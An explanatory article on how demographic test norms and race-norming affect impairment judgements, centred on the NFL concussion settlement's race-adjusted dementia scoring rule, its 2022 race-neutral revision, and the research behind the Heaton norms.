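# Group-specific baselines in automated assessment and the lessons of demographic test norms

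## How a test score is compared with a baseline

Norms are tables or formulas that convert a raw test score into a standing relative to other people. Psychologists build them from a reference sample of healthy people who have taken the same test, and use them to judge whether someone's memory, attention or speed of thought is lower than it should be. The baseline is the score that the norms predict for a healthy person. A common baseline gives everyone the same expected score, while a group-specific baseline gives each group its own. With baselines for each age group, for example, a 75-year-old woman is compared with other people in their seventies. When the groups are defined by race, the practice is called race-norming.

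An automated assessment is any fixed rule or learned model (one whose rule comes from fitting data) that turns measurements into a score or a decision. This includes an app that scores its user immediately and a printed formula, such as the race-adjusted one used to determine payments in the US National Football League's concussion settlement until 2022. In every case, someone has to choose the baseline before the first person takes the test.

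### From a raw result to a judgement of impairment

Saying that someone is impaired implies that they have lost ability. Checking this directly would require measurements from before and after the illness or injury, but the earlier one rarely exists. According to *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* (Pluck, 2023), this is why clinicians rely on norms, using the average of the reference sample in place of the patient's premorbid ability, the level before the illness.

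The group average can be far from a person's own earlier score. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are; when scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The IQ range psychologists usually call normal, 70 to 130, is four standard deviations wide. Someone who starts near the top of that range can drop by a full standard deviation, which some definitions count as a significant decline, and still score above average.

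The arithmetic needs two numbers from the reference sample, its mean *m* and its standard deviation *s*. For a raw score *x*, the T score is

*T* = 50 + 10(*x* − *m*)/*s*

Suppose healthy people recall 40 words on average in a memory test, with a standard deviation of 8. A person who recalls 28 is 12 words, or 1.5 standard deviations, below the mean and gets a T score of 35. T scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 on every test, so a psychologist can compare a person's memory score with their reaction time.

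Classifying a person as impaired from a T score requires a cut-off, the score below which a person counts as impaired. If the cut-off is 35 and scores follow a bell curve, 6.7 per cent of healthy people fall below it and are wrongly classed as impaired. These are false positives. An ill person who scores above the cut-off is a false negative.

The cutoff could be set elsewhere. Hessen (2025), in *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination*, compares the main diagnostic systems for mild impairment. The criteria of the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association use scores 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for the patient's age and education, while DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, uses scores 1 to 2 below. Both systems give these as typical ranges for a clinician to weigh with everything else about the patient. A fixed cutoff at a T score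 of 35 leaves no room for that judgment, so it classifies scores of 34.9 and 35.1 differently. Fixed cutoffs are a bigger problem with long test batteries, because most healthy people who take 20 or more tests will score at least one standard deviation below the mean on one of them, according to work cited by Pluck.

A comparison also depends heavily on who was in the reference sample. Commercial airline pilots made up 28 per cent of the adult sample behind one version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a common test of mental flexibility, and students and their friends made up another 9 per cent. Pluck reports that the same performance on the Boston Naming Test can fall at the 2nd percentile or the 50th, depending on which published table the examiner uses. Marrie, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Regression-Based Norms for Cognitive Functioning of Persons With Multiple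 Sclerosis*, scored healthy Canadians against several sets of norms for the same three tests. About 7 per cent should have been classed as impaired. Among 39 healthy people in Nova Scotia, 30.8 per cent were classed as impaired on a word-learning test under norms from New York, and 25.6 per cent on a visual memory test under norms from Ontario. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce twelve impaired scores where about three were expected.

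### Predicting the expected score

The older way to make a group-specific baseline is to divide the reference sample into cells, such as women aged 60 to 69 with little schooling, and calculate the mean score for each. The cells soon get small. In *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores*, Scheffels, Ballasch and colleagues (2023) had records of nearly 5,000 patients at a hospital in Cologne and still had to accept cells of as few as ten people. The effort was worthwhile because age, gender and education together explained between 10 and 30 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the test.

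Regression-based norms do without cells. The test's developers fit one equation to the whole reference sample, and the equation predicts a person's score from age and education, often sex, and sometimes race. The T score then measures the gap between the actual score and the predicted one:

*T* = 50 + 10(*x* − predicted *x*)/*s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of those gaps in the reference sample.

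Rubin, Maki and colleagues (2026), in *BrainBaseline Assessment of Cognition and Everyday Functioning (“BRACE”-ing for the Future)*, published such equations for BRACE, a self-administered iPad test scored by software. Because they wanted to study people with HIV, their reference sample was 1,063 people without HIV from similar backgrounds. In one task, the user connects numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as possible. The equation predicts a time of about 52 seconds for a 60-year-old who finished high school and about 36 seconds for a 60-year-old who went to graduate school. If both take 75 seconds, the high-school graduate gets a T score of roughly 38 and the other roughly 27, so a cut-off of 35 classes only the person with graduate schooling as impaired.

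A race term enters the equation in the same way. Marrie and colleagues published norms for a test of processing speed with and without one. In the version with race, being white adds 1.84 points to the expected score, on a scale where the standard deviation among healthy people is 3. So if a white person and a non-white person of the same age, sex and schooling get the same score, the non-white person's adjusted score is about 0.6 standard deviations higher. The reference sample for that coefficient had 96 people, 17 of whom were not white.

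### Two groups and one cut-off

A made-up example shows how the choice of baseline affects errors. Groups A and B have the same spread of scores, but healthy members of B average 0.5 standard deviations lower than healthy members of A. The cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations below A's healthy mean, a T score of 35 on A's norms. An illness lowers the score of everyone who has it by 1.5 standard deviations.

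When both groups are scored against A's norms, 6.7 per cent of healthy people in A fall below the cut-off, compared with 15.9 per cent in B, because the average healthy score in B is half a standard deviation lower. Among ill people, A's average is exactly at the cut-off, so the test detects 50 per cent of them. B's average is half a standard deviation below the cut-off, so the test detects 69 per cent. Giving B its own baseline lowers B's cut-off to 30 on A's scale, and B's percentages then match A's.

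| | Group A | Group B, common baseline | Group B, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on A's T scale | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Healthy people classed as impaired (false positives) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Ill people classed as impaired | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Ill people classed as healthy (false negatives) | 50% | 31% | 50% |

If B is switched to its own baseline, then out of 1,000 healthy and 1,000 ill members, 92 fewer healthy people are wrongly labelled ill, but 191 more ill people are missed. The test does not get better at telling ill from healthy within B, because adding the same number to everybody's score leaves their order unchanged. Under either baseline, a randomly chosen healthy member of B outscores a randomly chosen ill one 86 per cent of the time. The total number of errors in B falls only if fewer than about a third of the members tested are ill. Moving the cut-off on a common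 baseline cannot equalise the rates at which healthy people in the two groups are wrongly labelled, because any shared cut-off is closer to B's healthy mean than to A's.

A gap of half a standard deviation is realistic. In *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3 neuropsychological test*, Chan, Dodge and colleagues (2025) analysed 14,389 African American and White volunteers at US Alzheimer's research centres. After adjustment for age, sex, education, health and route of recruitment, African American participants started between 0.10 and 0.59 standard deviations lower than White participants, depending on the test, and 0.49 lower on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment. The two groups then declined at about the same rate, which lends some support to the assumption that illness lowers both groups' scores by the same amount. Volunteers at specialist centres are not representative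 of the country, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

The assumption that both groups' scores are equally spread is less reliable. Rubin and colleagues used one baseline for both sexes, and on the simplest BRACE task 14 per cent of women without HIV scored below 35, compared with 5.7 per cent of men. The women's mean was only 0.2 standard deviations lower, and much of the difference in low scores came from the women's scores being more spread out. Correcting for that would require a separate standard deviation for women as well as a separate expected score.

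### Who gains from a lower expected score

A group-specific baseline raises the standing of everyone in the lower-scoring group, and whether that helps them depends on what the score is used for. For example, a member of group B may have a T score of 33 on group A's norms and 38 on B's own. If she must prove a deficit to claim compensation, using B's norms makes her lose her case, because 33 is below the cut-off and 38 is above it. If she is applying for a job that goes to the highest scorers, using B's norms moves her up the list.

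Race-norming in the United States has favored Black people in some cases and disadvantaged them in others. The public employment service adjusted its job-aptitude test by race so that more Black and Latino applicants would be hired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. In an example from Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the scheme, a raw score of 300 became 83 for a Black applicant, 67 for a Latino applicant, and 45 for a white or Asian one. In the NFL settlement, as Pluck explains, expected scores were lower for Black players, so a white claimant with the same test results was likely to receive more money.

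Sometimes the same score is used both to grant a benefit and to impose a restriction. A diagnosis of cognitive impairment may get a patient treatment but also cause him to lose his driving licence, so a baseline that makes the diagnosis less likely will help him keep his licence but make treatment harder to get.

### Age and race

Few people object to adjusting for age. Almost all tests of cognitive impairment come with corrections for age and education, and Pluck, who is critical of norms in general, thinks that they handle age well. The main objection concerns accuracy. Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2022), in *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?*, model the raw score as a sum:

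raw score = constant + effect of age + effect of education + effect of impairment + noise

Correction subtracts the age and education terms. Age is a cause of dementia as well as slowing people down on the test, so a low raw score is evidence of illness partly because it suggests that the person is old. The corrected score discards that evidence. Under the assumptions above, the raw score is therefore better than the corrected one at identifying impaired people, and earlier studies of real screening tests mostly found the same. If age only slowed people down, correction would remove noise and separate the ill from the healthy more sharply. For a doctor who wants to know who has dementia now, a prediction that uses the raw score, age and education together is in principle better than either score. It does not tell her how far an individual has fallen from what is usual at his age, which the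 correction was meant to measure.

Adjusting for race is more disputed because race is a proxy for something unmeasured, such as the quality of a person's schooling. Jerjes and Harding (2026), in *Beyond the cut-off*, accept an adjustment for education when its effect on both kinds of error is disclosed, and regard race, treated as a biological fact, as the least defensible basis for moving a threshold. Test developers have also been moving away from race adjustment. The cognitive tests in the NIH Toolbox, a computerised battery from the US National Institutes of Health, used to offer a score adjusted for race and other characteristics, but the third version replaced it with one adjusted for age and education. Rubin and colleagues left race out of their main equations for BRACE, citing long-standing concerns in the field, but they also published a set that includes it, and scoring software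 could use either.

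## The NFL concussion settlement: a race-adjusted payment rule and its revision

Retired players began suing the National Football League in 2011, accusing it of hiding what it knew about the risks of repeated concussions. The two sides reached a settlement in 2013 and removed its $765 million limit in 2014, and Judge Anita Brody of the federal court in Philadelphia approved it in 2015. The NFL admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to fund 65 years of payments to men who had retired before July 2014 and developed certain brain diseases. Payments range from $25,000 to $5 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Timely medical reports remain a challenge for NFL’s concussion settlement program* (2025). By the 2017 deadline, 20,558 players or their representatives had registered, and 12,837 of them met the basic conditions for taking part, according to Brooklyn Law School's *NFL Concussion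 Settlement Five Years Later*.

A qualified doctor's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or ALS (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement) was enough for payment. Other dementia has no such clear label, so the lawyers wrote a scoring rule with three grades. Players graded Level 2 (moderate dementia) or Level 1.5 (early dementia) could receive money, while those graded Level 1 (a milder impairment) could receive only further testing and treatment. Race-norming affected all three grades.

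### How the rule turned test scores into money

The rule is in the exhibits to the June 2014 agreement. An examination produced 22 test results in five domains of ability: six in complex attention and processing speed, four in executive function (planning, reasoning and switching between tasks), six in learning and memory, three in language and three in visual perception. The examiner converted each result into a T score. Each examination also included at least seven checks for faking or lack of effort.

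The number of low scores a man needed depended on his estimated premorbid ability. The examiner placed him in one of three bands: below average (an estimated IQ under 90), average (90 to 109) or above average (above 110, which left an IQ of exactly 110 in no band). The reasoning was that a man who had never done well on tests would have some low scores without being ill, so he had to show more of them, or lower ones.

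| Estimated premorbid IQ | Level 1 | Level 1.5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90 | 3 T scores below 35 | 4 below 35, or 3 below 35 including 2 below 30 | 3 below 30 |
| 90 to 109 | 2 below 35 | 3 below 35, or 2 below 35 including 1 below 30 | 2 below 30 |
| Above 110 | 2 below 35 | 3 below 37, including 2 below 35 | 3 below 35 |

The same scores could put men at different levels depending on their estimated IQ band. Three T scores of 34 in attention put a man at Level 1 if his estimated IQ was 85, at Level 1.5 if it was 100 and at Level 2 if it was 115. The tables for the other domains differed slightly. In executive function, for example, the two lower bands had the same cut-offs, and in language and visual perception the cut-offs were a few points higher.

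To reach a level overall, a man had to reach it in at least two domains, including at least one of attention, executive function and memory. There also had to be concern that his abilities had declined, and his trouble in everyday life had to match the level on a standard dementia scale. The deficits could not come solely from delirium, drug or alcohol abuse, or the side effects of medicine.

The drafters explained that they wanted Level 1.5 scores to fall about 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations below the player's expected premorbid level, and Level 2 scores about 2 standard deviations below. The rule was therefore meant to measure each player's decline from his own earlier ability, but it estimated that ability from norms and a short reading test rather than from test results from before his career.

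The size of an award depended on the level and on the man's age at diagnosis.

| Age at diagnosis | Level 1.5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 45–49 | $950,000 | $1,900,000 |
| 50–54 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 55–59 | $475,000 | $950,000 |
| 60–64 | $290,000 | $580,000 |
| 65–69 | $190,000 | $380,000 |
| 70–74 | $105,000 | $210,000 |
| 75–79 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
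| 80 and over | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The figures for ages 45 to 79 are averages for each age group, while the top row gives the maximum and the bottom row the minimum. The administrator then adjusted these amounts for inflation and made deductions for a short career, an earlier stroke or traumatic brain injury, or, in some cases, skipping the programme's baseline examination. Awards fall steeply with age, so a later diagnosis can mean a much smaller payment. At Level 1.5, the average is $475,000 for men diagnosed between 55 and 59 and $290,000 for those diagnosed between 60 and 64.

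The parties amended the agreement in February 2015 at Brody's request but did not change the scoring. A summary by the law firm PMKM lists changes such as partial credit for seasons in the league's European competition and a promise to pay for baseline examinations if the original $75 million ran out. The final agreement has the same structure of domains, bands and cut-offs, as cited in *Brief in Support of Motion for Relief Under Article XXVII*, the 2020 court filing in which two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, challenged the use of race.

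### Two places where race could enter

The drafters chose the tests partly because each had separate norms for white and African American people. An examiner who used the African American norms gave a Black player a higher T score for the same raw result, so fewer of his scores fell below 35.

Race could also affect the estimate of premorbid ability. Examiners used the Test of Premorbid Functioning, in which a person reads words aloud, and could combine the result with personal details or use only those details. The simplest version used sex, education and race. A lower estimate could move a man into the bottom band, where he needed more low scores to qualify. Under the agreement, the clinician was to choose the version that suited the patient's background and any reading or language problems.

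Using race in both places counts the same gap twice. Suppose a Black player was exactly average for his group before his injuries. On the African American norms, his expected T score is 50, the same as an average white player's on white norms, so he is no more likely to have low scores by chance. But his estimated IQ is on a scale for the whole population, so it can still put him in the bottom band, where he needs extra low scores to make up for a disadvantage that the norms have already removed.

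### A worked example

This case is invented, but it uses the agreement's own thresholds. A man is 57 when he is diagnosed, and his estimated premorbid IQ is 91. Healthy people average 10 on each test, with a standard deviation of 3. He scores 5 on three of the six attention tests and on three of the four executive tests, and his other results are normal. He meets all the other conditions. Each of the six low results gives

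*T* = 50 + 10(5 − 10)/3 = 33.3

He has three T scores below 35 in each of two domains, which meets the middle band's criterion for Level 1.5 in both. The average award for his age group is $475,000.

If the examiner instead uses a group-specific baseline with a mean of 8.5, the player's same results each give a T score of 50 + 10(5 − 8.5)/3 = 38.3. None is below 35, so he reaches no level in any domain and gets neither an award nor medical benefits.

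Finally, suppose the T scores stay at 33.3 but a race term lowers his estimated IQ from 91 to 88. This puts him in the bottom band, where three attention scores below 35 count only as Level 1. Executive function still reaches Level 1.5, but he needs two domains at that level, so he gets medical benefits but no award.

| Healthy mean used | Estimated IQ | T score | Attention | Executive function | Outcome |
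|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 33.3 | Level 1.5 | Level 1.5 | Average award of $475,000 |
| 8.5 | 91 | 38.3 | None | None | Nothing |
| 10 | 88 | 33.3 | Level 1 | Level 1.5 | Medical benefits only |

Requiring several low scores made the choice of baseline matter more than it does with a single test. In the earlier example of groups A and B, giving B its own baseline cut the share of its ill members below the cut-off on one test from 69 to 50 per cent. If the six attention results were independent, the share of ill members with at least three below 35 would fall from 92 to 66 per cent, and the share of healthy members who wrongly meet that condition would fall from 5.5 to 0.5 per cent. Real test results are correlated, so the true effect is probably smaller, but more ill men would still go unpaid and fewer healthy men would be paid.

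### The 2017 guide and the NFL's appeals

The agreement allowed race-based norms but did not require them. In 2017 the NFL and class counsel, the court-appointed lawyers for all the players, wrote a confidential guide for the programme's clinicians. They recommended either the "full demographic correction" in one scoring program, which includes race, or the Heaton norms. Robert Heaton and colleagues published these tables with separate reference samples for African American and white adults. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Fix to Stem Race Bias in NFL Concussion Deal* (2022), neurologists devised this kind of two-track scoring in the 1990s as a crude allowance for social background, and experts say it was never meant to decide payouts.

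Nobody told the players about the race adjustments. *All in Their Heads*, an academic chapter on the campaign against race-norming, reports that the Heaton norms were introduced in 2017, two years after the court approved the settlement, and that former players could not see the manual that explained the adjustments.

Henry, who had played eight seasons for the Pittsburgh Steelers, had his first examination under the settlement in August 2017. The doctor found Level 1.5 impairment in executive function and Level 2 in memory and language. According to the decision, his claim failed because the examiner had used "incorrect normative scores" and several results changed under the Heaton norms. In December 2019 a second clinician scored him with a model that included race and found no impairment at Level 1.5 or above in any domain. According to his brief, one T-score point on a single test kept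 him from Level 1.5 in two domains. The second clinician thought the different norms might explain some of the change since 2017.

Davenport's neuropsychologist declined to use the African American norms. In November 2019 he found Level 1.5 impairment in executive function and Level 2 in language, and the administrator told Davenport that he would be paid. The NFL appealed, arguing that his T scores, recalculated with the Heaton norms, showed no qualifying impairment in any domain. In August 2020 the special masters, whom Brody had appointed to help oversee the programme, found that the race adjustment would have moved one of his scores by almost a full standard deviation, twice the shift in the worked example. They also accepted that norms specific to African Americans produce more false negatives and could deny some men compensation solely because of race. But they left the norms in place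 as the usual method and sent the case back for the neuropsychologist to explain why he had not used them.

The NFL and Christopher Seeger, the players' lead lawyer, both said that race-norming had never been mandatory. Seeger said that the choice was up to the examining doctors and that he had opposed some of the league's appeals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal judge tosses suit over ‘race-norming’ in NFL dementia tests* (2021). They were right about the 2014 text, but in practice a clinician who left race out had to expect a challenge. The league appealed some Black players' claims because their scores had no race adjustment, according to Axios' *NFL pledges to halt "race-norming" practice, review past brain injury cases* (2021). Henry and Davenport quote league filings that described the Heaton norms as "mandated" in the baseline programme, and a 2018 report in which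 a consultant to the appeals panel wrote that the guidelines required them for several tests. They picked these quotations to win their case, but the special masters' decision also favoured the adjustment, since it required clinicians to give reasons for leaving it out but not for including it.

### The lawsuit and the mediation

Henry and Davenport went to court on 25 August 2020, five days after the special masters' ruling. In one filing they asked Brody to declare that the settlement did not require race-norming and that using it against Black players was unlawful. They also asked that any affected player be allowed to have his existing raw results rescored, with the new claim dated from his original test. The date mattered because the award table depended on age at diagnosis. If the 57-year-old in the worked example had to start again and got his diagnosis at 61, the average award for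 his age group would be $290,000 instead of $475,000. In the other filing, they brought a separate class action for race discrimination on behalf of Black players. That December the neuropsychologist Katherine Possin, interviewed for UCSF's *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* (2020), called for replacing race with measures of language, literacy and occupation.

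On 8 March 2021 Brody dismissed the class action. In an order in the main case the same day, Brody (2021) wrote that she "remains concerned about the race-norming issue" and sent the NFL and Seeger's firm to mediation before a magistrate judge. The players' lawyer, Cyril Smith, objected that she had asked the people who created the system to repair it, according to Good Morning America's *Judge orders NFL, class counsel to ‘address the concerns’ about race-norming*. His clients' lawyers later joined the talks. Ken Jenkins, a former player, and his wife Amy Lewis gathered thousands of petition signatures and pressed the Justice Department to investigate.

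In June 2021 the NFL promised to stop race-norming and to review past claims. It announced a panel of neuropsychologists, including three Black doctors, to propose new norms, which would also apply to old claims that had failed only because of the race adjustment. Seeger, who had earlier played down the problem, apologised to Black players and their families, according to Athletic Business' *NFL to End 'Race-Norming' in Brain Injury Settlements*.

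The league did not concede that anyone had lost money. As late as October 2021, it still asserted that race-norming had not made it harder for Black players to qualify, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2021). This is hard to believe because a lower expected score always raises a player's T score, so the assertion could be true only if almost none of the Black claimants had results near a cut-off. By then the administrator had rejected 1,435 dementia claims, many or most of them from Black players, according to Insurance Journal's *NFL to Offer to Changes to ‘Race-Norming’ Testing Formula* (2021).

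### The 2022 agreement

Brody approved the revised plan on 4 March 2022. Black players whose dementia claims had failed could seek to have their old tests rescored or take new ones, and future examinations would use a formula that did not include race. The NFL again admitted no wrongdoing. Brad Karp, a lawyer for the NFL, said that the new process would ensure "diagnostic accuracy and fairness", according to Good Morning America. The expert panel was to develop permanent replacement norms.

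A formula without race still needs a baseline, and the choice affects who is paid. In the worked example, the two healthy means were 10 and 8.5. If the common baseline is 10, a man with six results of 5 gets the award whatever his race. If the baseline is 9.25, halfway between the two means, and the standard deviation stays at 3, each of his T scores is 35.8, just above the cut-off, and he gets nothing. Both formulas are race-neutral, but the second would deny awards to white players who would have qualified under the old rule.

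Players also faced obstacles to payment other than race-adjusted scoring. By March 2022, more than 3,300 players or their families had sought awards, over 2,000 of them for dementia. The programme had paid about three in ten of the dementia claims and refused a third, with the rest still under review, according to Claims Journal. David Hoffman, a special master, had recently ruled on the claim of a Black former player who died at 57. Medical records showed progressive cognitive decline, and an examination after his death found advanced chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Hoffman concluded that the claim would have failed even with race-blind scoring, because the evidence did not fit the settlement's categories. The settlement pays for CTE only if the player died before April 2015 and doctors diagnosed it after his death. The deadline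 was meant to avoid giving players a reason to kill themselves.

### What the rescoring found

In 2022 the administrator automatically rescored the tests of 646 men who had not originally qualified but met the other criteria for a claim. Sixty-one of them now qualified for awards and 246 for medical benefits, a total of 307 men, or 48 per cent. An early wire report carried by KGUN 9 put the number of awards at 51. That figure was for men who qualified on both their condition and the length of their careers, which may explain why it is lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer later gave the total as 308.

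Most of the men who gained from the revision got medical benefits, not cash. These benefits were worth up to $35,000 each, or at most $8.6 million for 246 men. Dementia awards averaged about $600,000 at the time, and 61 awards of that size would total about $37 million. News reports had predicted that the revision could cost the league $100 million or more, but that figure included men who would take new tests or file new claims.

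The scoring method decided the outcome for nearly half of these men. The results do not show which method was more accurate, because nobody compared the old and new classifications with an independent diagnosis. Some of the 307 were presumably ill men whom the old norms had missed, and others may have been healthy men whom the new formula wrongly classed as impaired. All 307 had also met the programme's other criteria, which probably reduced the number of healthy men among them but did not guarantee that there were none.

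The unchanged results of 339 men are just as hard to interpret. Some of the men may have been healthy. Others may have been ill, like the man who died at 57, but had fewer low scores than required. Independent neurologists have argued that the programme's assessments differ from those dementia specialists normally use.

The 48 per cent figure also covers only the men whose tests were automatically rescored. It leaves out players who never filed a claim, perhaps because an early test result discouraged them, and those who chose to be tested again. It does not separate the effect of using race in the T scores from the effect of using it to estimate premorbid ability.

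The Boston University CTE Center has studied 33 former players who took the settlement's tests while alive and whose donated brains showed CTE. Memory problems were the most common finding, present in 63 per cent, according to Good Morning America. Since all 33 men had the disease, the study can give some idea of how often the tests miss it, but not of how often they wrongly class healthy men as impaired. It also did not compare race-based with race-neutral scoring. To choose between the two methods, researchers would need to score both sick and healthy players each way.

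### The replacement norms and the programme since 2022

The panel hoped to deliver permanent race-neutral norms within a year of the revised agreement taking effect, according to Good Morning America's *Neuropsychologists call for elimination of race-norming in clinical tests*. One of its members, Anthony Stringer, also chaired a committee for a professional body of neuropsychologists, which was rethinking the use of race in tests generally. It is unclear whether the settlement programme adopted the permanent norms. The Inquirer's 2025 article on the special masters' review of the programme describes the end of race-norming but does not mention any replacement norms. If not, the programme is still deciding dementia claims with a scoring method meant to be temporary.

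From 2017 to May 2025, 1,846 retired players received a total of over $1.3 billion from the programme, almost twice the league's original offer. By then the average wait for an appointment had fallen to 134 days, but the special masters still struggled to get doctors to submit their assessments on time, and the programme had removed some who did not. Disagreements between doctors caused further delay. Frank LeMaster, a former Philadelphia Eagles linebacker, was diagnosed with impairment in 2020, but the programme's doctors could not agree how severe it was and his claim failed. He went through the process again and won $134,000 before legal fees. The last of the money arrived in March 2023, a few days after he died at 71.

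The most serious dispute of 2026 concerned Parkinson's disease, which the programme pays for on a doctor's diagnosis, without counting low T scores. In June the special masters barred five law firms from handling further claims. According to *Law firms cheated in filing claims with NFL's $1 billion concussion settlement* (Johnson, 2026), the special masters found that the firms had steered clients towards doctors who would diagnose Parkinson's whether or not the men had symptoms. The firms had worked on the claims of 98 players. The programme had already approved 57 of these claims, for more than $95 million. The 37 pending claims will fail, although those players can apply again. The approved claims were worth more than twice the estimated value of the 61 dementia awards from the rescoring.

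The players' lawyers had forecast 14 Parkinson's and 18 ALS awards over the whole 65 years, but the programme approved 81 and 30 in its first 18 months, according to Sports Litigation Alert. Some of that excess may be because more players were ill than the lawyers had assumed. Still, the fraud shows why the NFL would want fixed scoring rules for dementia, where a doctor's opinion is easier to dispute than a test result. Strict rules make it harder for a dishonest doctor to get a claim paid. They can do this without including race, because the cut-offs, the effort checks and the required evidence of trouble in daily life work the same way with a common baseline.

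### The separate disability plan

Retired players also have disability and retirement plans negotiated by the NFL and the players' union. These plans are legally separate from the concussion settlement, and the 2022 revision did not apply to them. The plans' administrators had also used race-based adjustments in cognitive tests, and former players sued over this in federal court in Maryland.

On 29 May 2026 the parties asked the court to approve a deal under which the plans would stop using race-based adjustments and would use agreed race-neutral methods to rescore the tests of non-white players who had sought benefits for cognitive impairment since 2012 (Bloomberg Government, *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming*, 2026). The judge gave preliminary approval on 1 June (Mealey's, *‘Rescoring’ Settlement In NFL Benefits Lawsuit Wins Preliminary Approval*, 2026). By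 the end of September more than 100 former players had filed objections (Florio, *More than 100 former players object to settlement of class action*, 2026). If the deal becomes final, the plans will rescore tests that are up to 14 years old. The new scores will describe the players' condition when they took the tests, and many of them have since become sicker.

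## The case for group-specific norms

The race-specific tables that the NFL cited in its appeals came out of an effort to stop psychologists from misdiagnosing healthy Black people with brain disease. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (2021) says in its *Position Statement on Race Norms* that the tables are meant to compare each patient with an appropriate reference group, and that race is only one of their variables, alongside age, education and sex. Most cognitive tests have no race-specific norms, and test developers have recruited too few minority participants, and too unevenly, to create many. Defenders of such norms make a clinical argument about misdiagnosis and a statistical one about prediction. Both arguments support taking race into account, but they lead to different methods.

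### Healthy people with low scores

In 1991 Robert Heaton, a neuropsychologist at the University of California, San Diego, published the first Heaton norms with Igor Grant and Charles Matthews. The norms covered the Halstead-Reitan battery, a long set of tests for brain damage, and corrected scores for age, education and sex. Heaton's group revised them in 2004, adding separate tables for African American and white adults.

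Norman, Moore and colleagues (2011), with Heaton as senior author, describe how they make such norms in *Demographically Corrected Norms for African Americans and Caucasians*. They first rank the reference sample's raw scores and convert them to a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. They then fit separate regression equations on age, education and sex for white and Black participants, and calculate T scores from each group's own spread of prediction errors. Race determines which equation the examiner uses but is not a term in either one.

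Their reference sample was 143 white and 103 Black adults in San Diego, all healthy volunteers from the comparison group of an HIV study. The two groups were close in age and years of education, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a neurological disorder or a current substance use disorder. Black participants still averaged 0.37 to 0.74 standard deviations lower on ten scores from four tests of memory and executive function. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Demographically Corrected Norms for the California Verbal Learning Test* (Norman, Evans and colleagues, 2000), used data from 549 white and 357 Black adults to make norms for a test of learning word lists.

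Both studies used a cut-off of 40, one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16 per cent of healthy people should have fallen below it. The table shows how many did.

| Healthy adults | Below the cut-off on earlier norms | Below the cut-off on norms that include race |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults, word-list test (2000) | 46% | 17.8% |
| Black adults, ten memory and executive scores (2011) | 24–49% | 13–16% |
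| White adults, the same ten scores (2011) | 8–26% | 12–17% |

Differences in age, education and sex explain only part of the excess. When the researchers corrected scores on the word-list test for those three variables but not race, 36 per cent of healthy Black adults still fell below the cut-off.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2011 the researchers scored the same people whose results they had used to fit the equations, so a figure near 16 per cent was almost certain, and they had no second sample to check it on. The case rests on the middle column, where between a quarter and a half of healthy Black adults look impaired on tests that psychologists use every day. Dotson (2008) cites four earlier studies from other laboratories in which cognitively normal African Americans were more likely than white people to be wrongly diagnosed as impaired.

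Some of these healthy people might have had an illness that nobody had noticed yet. That is unlikely in the San Diego sample, whose average age was about 40, but a serious possibility among older people. Daniel, Werry and Bergström (2019), in *Group Differences in Normal Neuropsychological Test Performance*, reduced the risk by choosing volunteers at US Alzheimer's centres who had no diagnosis of dementia within five years. The sample had 5,311 white and 1,098 Black participants, with an average age of 75. When the norms combined the two groups, too many Black participants scored in the below-average and low-average ranges on all 11 measures, and too many white participants in the high-average and superior ranges. Separate norms removed the imbalance, again largely because they are designed to. Dementia can take longer than five years to show, so a few of the low scores may still have been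 early disease.

Among patients, the same excess of low scores can look like an effect of illness. *Neurocognitive Function in HIV Infected Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy* reports on 557 people in treatment for HIV. On standard norms, 67 per cent of Black patients and 17 per cent of white patients scored more than one standard deviation below the mean. A doctor who did not know how healthy Black people score on these tests could conclude that HIV had damaged the brains of Black patients about four times as often as those of white patients.

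### How the adjustment changes with age

Norman and colleagues fitted separate equations because age and education affected scores differently in the two groups. On one of their tests, people study a page of simple figures and redraw them from memory, for up to 36 points. Suppose that a white man and a Black man, both of whom finished high school, each score 15. The 2011 equations give them these T scores:

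| | Both aged 25 | Both aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32 | 37 |
| Black man | 33 | 46 |

At 25, race makes almost no difference, and both men fall below the cut-off of 40. At 55, only the white man falls below it. The expected score declines more than twice as fast with age in the Black sample as in the white sample, so the adjustment for race grows from one point at 25 to nine at 55.

Norman and colleagues could not say why. They suggest that older Black Americans went to much worse schools than younger ones, and that age-related medical conditions may differ between the groups. If the cause is schooling, the 55-year-old probably never did well on this kind of test, and a T score of 46 is fair to him. If the cause is a condition such as high blood pressure, his memory may have got worse, and the norms would hide the decline. The researchers tested each person only once, so they cannot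 tell whether the older generation started lower or declined faster.

### What Heaton's group wants norms to do

According to Norman and colleagues, corrected norms estimate the difference between a person's current performance and what would be expected from that person with a healthy brain. They consider these norms much less suitable for measuring absolute ability, such as whether someone can manage a particular everyday task. Freedman and Manly, in a paper for the US National Academies, likewise hold that the purpose of an assessment should determine the comparison group.

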